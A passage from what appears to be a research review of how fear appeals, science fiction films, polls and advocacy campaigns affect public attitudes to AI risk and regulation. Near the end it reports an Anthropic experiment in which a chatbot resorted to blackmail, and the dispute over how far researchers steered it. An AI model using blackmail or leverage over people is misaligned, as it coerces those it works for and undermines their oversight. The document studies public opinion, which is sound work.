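The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. So making a danger feel close is not enough to win support for a policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage and was more politically divisive. In the science experiment, attitudes hardly changed among people who already knew something about the subject. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different stories and policy questions, which may have contributed to the difference.

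If people don't yet hold firm opinions about superintelligence, personal stories might increase support for controlling it, as they did for satellite security. This effect would become less likely as the subject became more familiar and more partisan.

The satellite experiment also gives some indirect evidence about stories that leave out a remedy. About one in six substantive complaints was that the story did not explain how the attack caused the disruption, or how better policy could have prevented it. Support still rose by more than half a standard deviation. As in Roniger's experiment, the survey itself named the remedies, such as more spending on satellite security.

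Such stories could be of only limited use in warnings about extinction. A participant can picture her evening when card payments and navigation fail, but a story in which everyone dies leaves little of her ordinary life to describe. Over a third of the substantive complaints about the satellite stories were that they seemed implausible, and one person found hers "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI killing everyone would probably draw more such complaints.

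Personal stories don't always increase support. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,654 people read either a factual report on climate change or one of two AI-written letters from someone living in the future. Neither letter increased support for climate policy or willingness to donate more than the factual report did, and the more personalised letter did no better than the other. People may have had firmer opinions about climate change than about satellites. They also only read the letters, whereas people in the satellite experiment wrote much of the story themselves. In the 63-country climate trial, too, having people write their own letter raised policy support the most.

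### Four articles that would settle the question

None of these experiments varied the threat and the remedy separately. An experiment that did would need four groups, each reading a different article about the same company's AI system escaping in the same way. The system would cause a week of power cuts in two of the articles and kill most of humanity in the other two. One article in each pair would end by describing an international licensing agency and giving good reasons to think it would work, and the other would end with an equally long passage on the company's history.

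| | No remedy | Credible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | Group A | Group B |
| Mass death | Group C | Group D |

The important comparison is between groups A and C, because lower support for regulation in C than in A would mean that the frightening article backfires. Group D will probably support regulation more than C whichever theory is right, since even someone who feels no fear has more reason to support a law that works.

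Here are three invented sets of results for average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Possible result | A: power cuts, no remedy | B: power cuts, remedy | C: mass death, no remedy | D: mass death, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear backfires without a remedy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Fear helps, but helps more with a remedy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Fear helps equally with or without a remedy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

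The interaction between threat and efficacy is positive in the top two rows, but a campaigner with no remedy to offer should keep quiet only if the top row applies.

The experiment would have to be large. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen found that support for regulation rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, so a backlash might be just as small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in all. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruiting 6,400 people would cost about $53,000, close to what the lab requested for its entire project.

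Each group should read one of several articles, so that a single badly written one doesn't determine the result. Researchers should measure fear and efficacy right after the reading, then ask for people's own proposals before showing anyone a list of policies. A real petition would show whether any change in opinion led to action, and a second survey a month later would show whether the change lasted.

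Participants should also be free to stop reading without losing their payment, and the results should include those who stop. If more people stop reading the article about mass death when it offers no remedy, that would be the first direct evidence that people avoid a warning about AI because it lacks one.

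## Studies of films and fiction about AI

Many people believe that *The Terminator* (1984) and films like it have taught the public to fear AI. In *The Terminator*, a military AI system called Skynet becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals of AI significantly increase fear of it.

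Their search may have favoured this conclusion. They used "negative stereotypes" as a search term and accepted only journal articles that examined how such stereotypes influence attitudes. The review could easily have left out a study that only asked whether film fans feel differently about robots.

These films do not seem to dominate how people think about AI, since few people name them when asked about it. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, but 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Thirteen per cent mentioned a danger, such as surveillance, job losses or machines taking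 over the world. About 1 per cent mentioned both a danger and a work of science fiction.

People who mentioned a danger supported AI 0.26 points less than others on a five-point scale, while those who mentioned science fiction supported it about as much as others (−0.03). But short answers can leave out a film's influence, since someone who writes "robots taking over" may have got the idea from a film she saw years ago.

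### Film villains and "killer robots"

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment within the same survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people also read a sentence about its benefits, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both sentences. The researchers varied the pictures separately, showing people either no picture, the Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series).

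All participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the ratings for a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

| Sentence | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |
| Both | 2.55 |

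The only statistically significant difference was between the sentence about benefits and the sentence about dangers, and it was small (d = 0.17). Support was 0.09 points lower with the warning than with no sentence, but that difference could be due to chance.

The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but the effect of the text depended on the picture (p = 0.01). Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw villains such as the Terminator, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read about benefits and saw the Echo and Siri. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about AI to draw a conclusion from a picture without a sentence of similar meaning to help them interpret it.

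The 0.48-point difference probably exaggerates what the pictures added, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 0.3 points apart. The significant result is for the pattern across all 16 groups, so it doesn't by itself show that the villains made the warning more effective than the same warning with no picture.

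The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied opinion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In Good Authority, they describe a survey of 1,000 Americans, who reported which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards. Only some versions of the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

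Neither the name nor a reminder of the films made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and their opposition was even stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. This applied only to the most devoted fans.

Fans may oppose autonomous weapons for many reasons unrelated to films, but Young and Carpenter randomly chose who would answer the questions about films first. The stronger opposition among fans in that group therefore suggests that the stories influenced their answers. But the finding covers only a small part of the sample, and another experiment would need to confirm it.

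In earlier research, Carpenter found that people supported a campaign for a ban equally whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear people already had, although the name did seem to affect media coverage. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, describes research in which support for the weapons rose when people heard that the military had more need of them. The claim that a rival country will build dangerous AI first may therefore hurt a campaign against it more than the campaign's own choice of words.

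### People who watch science fiction

Most other studies are surveys that compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. As with the nuclear and climate films, people chose what to watch, so a difference between the groups may have existed before anyone saw a film.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes towards robots with an 11-item questionnaire. Contrary to the common belief, people who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (r = −0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes). Seeing each of three films with sympathetic robots, *Wall-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man*, was associated with slightly more positive attitudes. None of the films with menacing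 robots, including *The Terminator*, was significantly associated with attitudes.

Riek and colleagues recruited 132 of these people at a London screening of *Blade Runner* where the audience came in costume. The rest answered online. The researchers acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may already have been interested in technology. Their result is therefore weak evidence that robot films make people like robots, but it counts against the idea that fans of these films generally come to fear robots.

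Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. About 19 per cent thought AI could take over the world. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than people who didn't.

Nader and colleagues also report that people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover as people who disagreed. Their table gives the shares as 24 and 19 per cent. A gap of that size between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance, but the published p-value is 0.005, perhaps because the test also included people who were undecided about whether the portrayals were realistic.

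The difference in optimism was much larger. Excluding people with no clear view, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64 per cent of those who didn't. People who think films get AI right seem to expect a lot of the technology, which can include both friendly robots and a takeover. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found a similar mixture in a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that the tools would take jobs, so film fans' enthusiasm for AI doesn't show that they think it harmless.

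### The same people six months later

Brewer and colleagues' 2022 study gives better evidence because they surveyed 1,205 of their original respondents again in September and October 2020. This let them test whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their attitudes more than others by the autumn.

On average, each step up the four-step viewing scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, predicted a change of only 0.02 points in support for AI, which was measured from 0 to 4. Following technology news predicted a statistically significant rise of 0.10 points per step.

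Viewing did predict change in combination with other habits. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people followed technology news and how often they talked to friends, family or colleagues about new technology. With each habit scored from 0 to 3, their estimates imply that one more step of science fiction viewing changes later support for AI by:

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

| | Rarely talks about technology | Talks about it nearly every day |
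|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| Follows it nearly every day | +0.20 | −0.07 |

For someone with average habits, the effect is only about +0.01. The largest effects apply to people with unusual habits, such as discussing technology nearly every day but avoiding all news about it. Including the combinations of habits in the model also raised the share of variation it explained only slightly, from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

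Brewer and colleagues attribute the positive result for news and science fiction combined to the tone of the news. In a sample of 114 news stories from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 per cent as a danger. Reading such stories may have led film fans to see friendly machines as plausible and killer ones as exaggerated. By the same reasoning, if news coverage became more alarming, news and science fiction together would reduce support.

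To explain the negative combination, the researchers suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than films about helpful robots do. People who have just watched *The Matrix*, for example, might discuss whether machines could enslave us. This is plausible, but the survey didn't record which films people saw or what they said about them.

### Three ways a story could work

According to the communication scholar George Gerbner's cultivation theory, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Someone who watches crime dramas every night might overestimate how common murder is. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that watching films about rebellious machines for years will make people expect AI to rebel.

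The panel study was poorly suited to detect such a slow change. Someone who had watched these films since 1984 would already have formed her opinion by March 2020, and the analysis measured only change after that. But Brewer and colleagues also compared people's attitudes in March, when decades of viewing should already have affected their attitudes, and found no significant difference by viewing then either.

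Cultivation also requires stories to repeat much the same message, but science fiction contains both friendly and hostile machines, and researchers disagree about which are which. Duan and colleagues use Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as an example of the cold and emotionless stereotype, while Brewer and colleagues count him as a positive portrayal. Riek and colleagues classified *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as a film with negative robots, but Brewer and colleagues cite its robots as benign. Asking people how much science fiction they watch is therefore a poor measure of how many frightening stories they have seen.

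The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed a different mechanism, narrative transportation, in which people become so absorbed in a story that they stop arguing with it. A viewer who is anxious about whether the heroine will escape has little attention left to ask whether a machine could really want to kill her. If this is right, one gripping film could influence viewers more than ten dull ones. The experiments with pictures and labels can't test this, because a photograph of Ultron has no story to become absorbed in. Counting the films someone has seen can't test it either, because the count doesn't measure how absorbed they were.

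Films may also give people ready-made images for describing possible futures. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. One described a very negative future simply by saying "Like the Matrix!", and another said that *Terminator* had influenced him even though he hadn't seen it.

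This share is far higher than the 11 per cent in the American survey, but the two studies questioned people very differently. Brewer and colleagues gave respondents one text box, while Vicsek and Pinter interviewed people for at least half an hour and asked them to imagine the worst. Both results could be true if people know these stories well but seldom think of them until someone asks about a distant catastrophe.

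The students found it much harder to describe a good future. They mentioned better health care, smart homes and robots that do the washing-up, but usually briefly and without describing much other change in society. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They recommend exercises in which people agree on a desirable future and then work out the steps that would lead to it.

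The gap could matter for warnings that offer no remedy. A reader who can easily picture machines hunting people, but not a world that has kept powerful AI under control, may struggle to believe that a treaty would work, which would be a problem of response efficacy. But it is a guess that the gap extends to remedies, because the students described pleasant lives with AI and the researchers didn't ask them to imagine how a government might prevent a disaster.

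### When a danger resembles a film

A campaigner might also worry that fiction makes the danger look like fantasy. Someone who hears that an AI system could escape human control may think of *The Terminator* and stop listening.

The Budapest interviews give this worry some support. Only six of the 60 students thought science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two thought it highly realistic. Most thought it contained some truth that films had exaggerated, and many placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few said the relentless negativity had made them more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots.

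But they didn't test this, and the students' scepticism could have other causes. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 49 per cent called the AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic and 35 per cent called it realistic. Some of the sceptics may have doubted that machines could take over before they saw the films. Others may find the films unrealistic but still worry about AI. One member of the researchers' focus groups said that a disaster was realistic but would look nothing like the films, because a system that was very clever in one way and stupid in another would accidentally destroy the world while trying to optimise some product.

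Two of the experiments provide indirect evidence against the idea that a mere reminder of science fiction discredits a warning. In one, people who saw Skynet beside a warning were the least supportive of AI of any group. They should have remained fairly supportive if pictures of film villains made the warning look silly. In the other, answering questions about films first did not reduce opposition to autonomous weapons overall, and it increased opposition among the fans. Opposition should have fallen if thinking about films made these weapons seem like fantasy.

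However, neither experiment asked how likely or credible people found the danger, and autonomous weapons are much closer to existing technology than superintelligence is. Watching a whole film may also affect people differently from being reminded of one. British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that disasters like those on screen would happen.

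A direct test would give everyone the same factual warning about losing control of AI. One group would first watch a scene from *The Terminator*, and another would watch a similarly long and exciting scene without AI. Researchers would then ask how likely the danger is, how credible the warning was, and whether people support a particular law. A third group could see the *Terminator* scene followed by a sentence admitting that the warning sounds like science fiction, as Engagious did in its focus groups.

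### A film that ends with a request for a ban

Most of this research measured attitudes to AI or robots in general, which are a poor guide to policy support. A fan of *Star Trek* may want both public money for AI research and strict safety tests. Bingaman and colleagues asked about banning AI, but they combined the answers with those to two other questions, and a total ban goes far beyond what most campaigners want. Among the studies described here, only Carpenter's, which asked about the campaign against autonomous weapons, measured support for a proposal that campaigners were making.

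*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film about those weapons, makes the same proposal. The Future of Life Institute produced it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the film, a company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and fires an explosive into their skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film combines technologies that already exist and asks them to help prevent such weapons. The film is a fear appeal, unlike *The Terminator*, because it recommends a response to the threat it describes.

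Campaigners used the film to lobby governments, showing it in Geneva in November 2017 while diplomats were meeting there to discuss autonomous weapons. The screening is not evidence that the film changed any government's position. Governments had agreed in 2016, before the film existed, to hold these talks, and six years after its release the talks had still not produced a ban. Some specialists rejected the film's scenario. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued that governments could defend people against small drones and that terrorists would struggle to obtain them in large numbers.

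Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, a study of how science fiction relates to the effort to ban autonomous weapons. This kind of research can show how campaigners and diplomats use a film, but not what the public thinks of it.

*Slaughterbots* has millions of online views, but these don't show whether it turned anyone against autonomous weapons. A poll that found most people opposed to such weapons after 2017 doesn't show this either, because Carpenter had already found widespread opposition before the film appeared.

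The film would suit an experiment on whether frightening stories need to offer a remedy, because Russell's request comes after the drama ends. Researchers could show one group the whole film, another the film without his speech, and a third an unrelated film of the same length. They could compare how many in each group support a treaty and how many sign a petition for one.

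## Polls, searches and campaigns from 2023 to 2026

Experiments usually measure a warning's effect within minutes of people seeing it, but campaigners want to change what a whole country thinks. Public warnings since 2023 have included two open letters, *AI 2027*, the MIRI book, a cinema documentary and a growing number of sponsored videos. If these had changed many minds, repeated polls should show it. Worry about AI jumped in 2023, but on the longest-running question it has barely moved since, and few voters treat AI as a priority.

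### Questions that kept their wording

Polls can show a change in opinion only if the wording of the question stays the same. Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, lists a poll from August 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow down AI development, and another from March 2026 in which 66 per cent of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. The polls were run by different firms that asked different questions, so support may not have fallen. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare.

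Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series here. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
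| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The one before it had 5,023, according to MarketingProfs.

Concern about AI in Pew's polls rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Both open letters came out in those months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, so the rise can't be attributed to either the warnings or the technology. In the three years that followed, the share of people who were concerned stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, regardless of what campaigners published. However, Pew's question doesn't distinguish between kinds of concern, so someone who used to worry about chatbots in schools and now worries about extinction would give the same answer both times.

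YouGov has asked Americans more directly how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity. It first asked a very large sample shortly after the pause letter, then asked again that November in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov (2025) compares two later results, and MarketingProfs reports the one from late 2024.

| Dates of survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
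|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points to 37 per cent in the twenty months after the pause letter, then rose to 43 per cent in the first half of 2025. Each of the smaller surveys has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is nearly 6. The six-point rise is therefore only just larger than chance would easily produce.

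*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, when public opinion was turning against almost everything to do with AI. Between March and June that year, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 40 to 47 per cent, and the share who didn't trust it to give accurate information rose from 43 to 50 per cent. The scenario is about superintelligence, so it is unlikely to have caused the increased distrust of AI's accuracy.

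Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. The YouGov series supports this when measured from 2023, but not when measured from the end of 2024.

The last reading in the table came before MIRI's book, which appeared in September 2025. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people its question about society between 31 March and 2 April 2026, and 46 per cent expected negative effects, compared with 47 per cent the previous June. The share did not visibly change over the nine months that included the book's publication.

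Attitudes to AI did worsen in two other survey series in 2026. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, Americans became more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes, with the sharpest change among young adults (Gallup, 2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, according to Semafor. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Opinion moved most on jobs, and people can form a view about jobs from their own workplace without hearing any warnings about extinction.

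### Support for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better test than most polls because most of its respondents answered twice. The Center interviewed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both rounds. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, opened in cinemas between the two rounds, on 27 March.

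| Opinion | February–March | June–July | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | −2 to +7 points |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 42% | 39% | −7 to +2 points |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 49% | 61% | +7 to +17 points |

Support for more regulation may have risen slightly or not at all. In the same four months, opposition to local data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, rose by 12 points, and by 15 among Republicans. So respondents could change their minds about AI quickly, and the survey could detect it, but they did so over the prospect of a data centre near their homes.

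The result makes it unlikely that the film and its publicity changed national opinion of regulation much within four months. The film may still have persuaded its audience. As with *The Day After Tomorrow*, even a large effect on a small audience would hardly move the national figure.

Most other polls on regulation were taken only once, and they show high support. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 48 per cent wanted AI "much more regulated" and another 27 per cent "somewhat more". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI. By May 2026, 77 per cent of voters in a Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara,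 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

### Likely extinction and the price of petrol

People can think AI may well kill everyone and still put it low on their list of problems. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all the voters surveyed, 25 per cent said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

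On these figures, about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. That is around 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else who ranked AI that highly. Rounding makes both numbers rough, but expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter called it a priority.

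The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because someone can care a good deal about her third most important issue. AI scores much higher when pollsters let people rate each issue separately. In a Fox News (2026) poll from 20–23 March, 66 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb. But more were that concerned about inflation (86 per cent), health care (81 per cent) and petrol prices (80 per cent).

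Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. This explanation relies on psychological distance, but defensive avoidance would produce the same answers. Because the poll didn't measure fear, its results can't distinguish between the two.

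### Do the people who see more risk want stricter laws?

National averages can hide a strong link between fear and policy support within the population. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, or future generations.

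After adjusting for age, politics, trust and other differences, Bullock and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down. They scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres able to train it and sentient machines.

These associations look enormous beside the 0.12 that Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's article added to support for regulation, but the two results fit together. A single warning shifts risk perception by only a fraction of a standard deviation. Suppose it shifts it by 0.2, and suppose the whole association is causal:

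change in support = 0.2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.1

So one would expect a strong link between fear and policy support even when individual warnings have small effects. But treating the link as entirely causal probably overstates the effect of fear, because people who already want AI banned may describe it as dangerous to justify their view.

The question format may also have inflated the result. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. All the statements about risk and bans were worded so that agreement raised the score, so these respondents would score high on both. One of the three statements about slowing AI down was worded the opposite way, which partly offsets this tendency, and the association between risk and support for slowing AI down was weaker.

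Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is close to collective efficacy. People who scored higher on the measure were more supportive of slowing AI (0.16) and of bans (0.12), but these associations were much weaker than those for perceived risk. The published models include trust and perceived risk only as additive terms, so they don't test the interaction that the EPPM predicts. The data are public, so anyone could test it.

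On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.86, where 4 is neutral) and mildly supported banning AI smarter than humans (4.66). Many evidently favoured a ban without expecting extinction.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from 26 to 28 June 2023. It uses a Bayesian network, which shows which answers help to predict which others. Ninety per cent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The best predictor of this view was their opinion of the European Union's planned AI law (32.9 per cent on the researchers' measure of influence), while having heard of the law barely helped to predict it (0.3 per cent). Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was by far the best predictor of people's opinion of the law (87.7 per cent).

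The detailed figures do not show that fear drives support for regulation by convincing people that present policy is too weak.

| Opinion of the EU law | Share who want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 93% |
| Appropriate | 92% |
| Too strict | 73% |
| Don't know | 88% |

People who found the law too weak were no keener on regulation than people who found it about right. Only those who found it too strict stood out, and they were a ninth of the sample. If fear works through this opinion alone, as the arrows in the diagram imply, about 91 per cent of the most fearful people would want legal requirements, compared with 88 per cent of the least fearful. When nine people in ten already say yes, fear has little left to add. (The large percentages seem to describe variation in the network's predictions rather than in people's answers. From the table above, opinions of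 the law account for only about 4 per cent of the ordinary variance in support.)

About 77 per cent of respondents had never heard of the EU law, yet only 8 per cent declined to judge it. At least two-thirds therefore gave an opinion on a measure that was new to them. People will usually give an opinion on a remedy if the poll question proposes one.

Surveys can avoid the problem that people approve of nearly every policy by asking them to choose between policies. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people this way in December 2025, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI at work, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were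 in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. The advantages of government over company rules and of international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier, found its effects on society unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not people's views of AI, so these links are again correlations.

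Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so the preference for international rules came from the other five countries. This should worry campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence, because such a treaty would most need the agreement of China and the United States. However, superintelligence was not among the three subjects, and support for international rules was strongest on warfare, where the danger crosses borders most obviously.

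### A documentary and the sponsored videos

In 2025 and 2026 several organisations stopped relying on experts and tried to reach the public through film and social media. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, follows Roher, an expectant father, as he asks prominent people in AI whether the technology will destroy or improve his child's world. The film's trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

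The film ends with a call to action by Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and a code that viewers can scan to reach a campaign website. Harris hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate. However, Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* reports that reviewers most often complained that the film offered little hard questioning and few concrete answers. The invitation to join a movement gives viewers something to do, but not much reason to think it will work.

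Other money went to people who already had an audience. The Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. At least 60 per cent of what they made during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could be automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

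ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. But one paid collaboration with an established YouTube channel received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about Anthropic's experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. It flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it went on to get 10 million views. This suggests that frightening words don't generally make people look away, but it is one video, and YouTube's recommendations may account for much of the difference. People may also have clicked on the murder title for entertainment, and view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

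Researchers could measure the film's effect by offering free tickets to a randomly chosen half of a survey panel and questioning everyone a month later. To avoid bias from worried people being the most likely to go, they would compare the two full halves, including people who never used their tickets.

### The charge of exaggeration

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt review, accuses *The AI Doc* of false balance. She argues that it presents people who predict extinction as the equals of leading scientists, and doesn't tell viewers about their more extreme proposals, such as Yudkowsky's that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. She also disputes three claims that the film leaves unchallenged:

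- An interviewee says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers pushed it towards blackmail and went through hundreds of prompts to get there.
- Connor Leahy, who is linked to ControlAI, says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI.
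- The journalist Karen Hao says that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replies that they use little water compared with, for example, golf courses, and that Hao had to correct a figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

Weiss-Blatt's first point is a fair criticism of how the film tells the story. But viewers need to know both that researchers designed the situation to elicit blackmail and that the model did it without being trained to. On the second point, she and Leahy are partly talking about different things. Most of the laws she lists govern what companies do with AI, and Leahy was talking about building it. Her third point has nothing to do with extinction.

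The film's cast partly answers the charge of imbalance. Roher also interviewed enthusiasts for rapid progress, the heads of three leading companies, and critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who reject the extinction story. Weiss-Blatt accepts that the optimists are heard, but objects that the film ends by recruiting for one side. Spartz could say that "murder" came from a detail in Anthropic's own paper. Hank Green, the *SciShow* presenter, is an odd choice for anyone trying to spread panic, because he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He told the Inquirer that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views.

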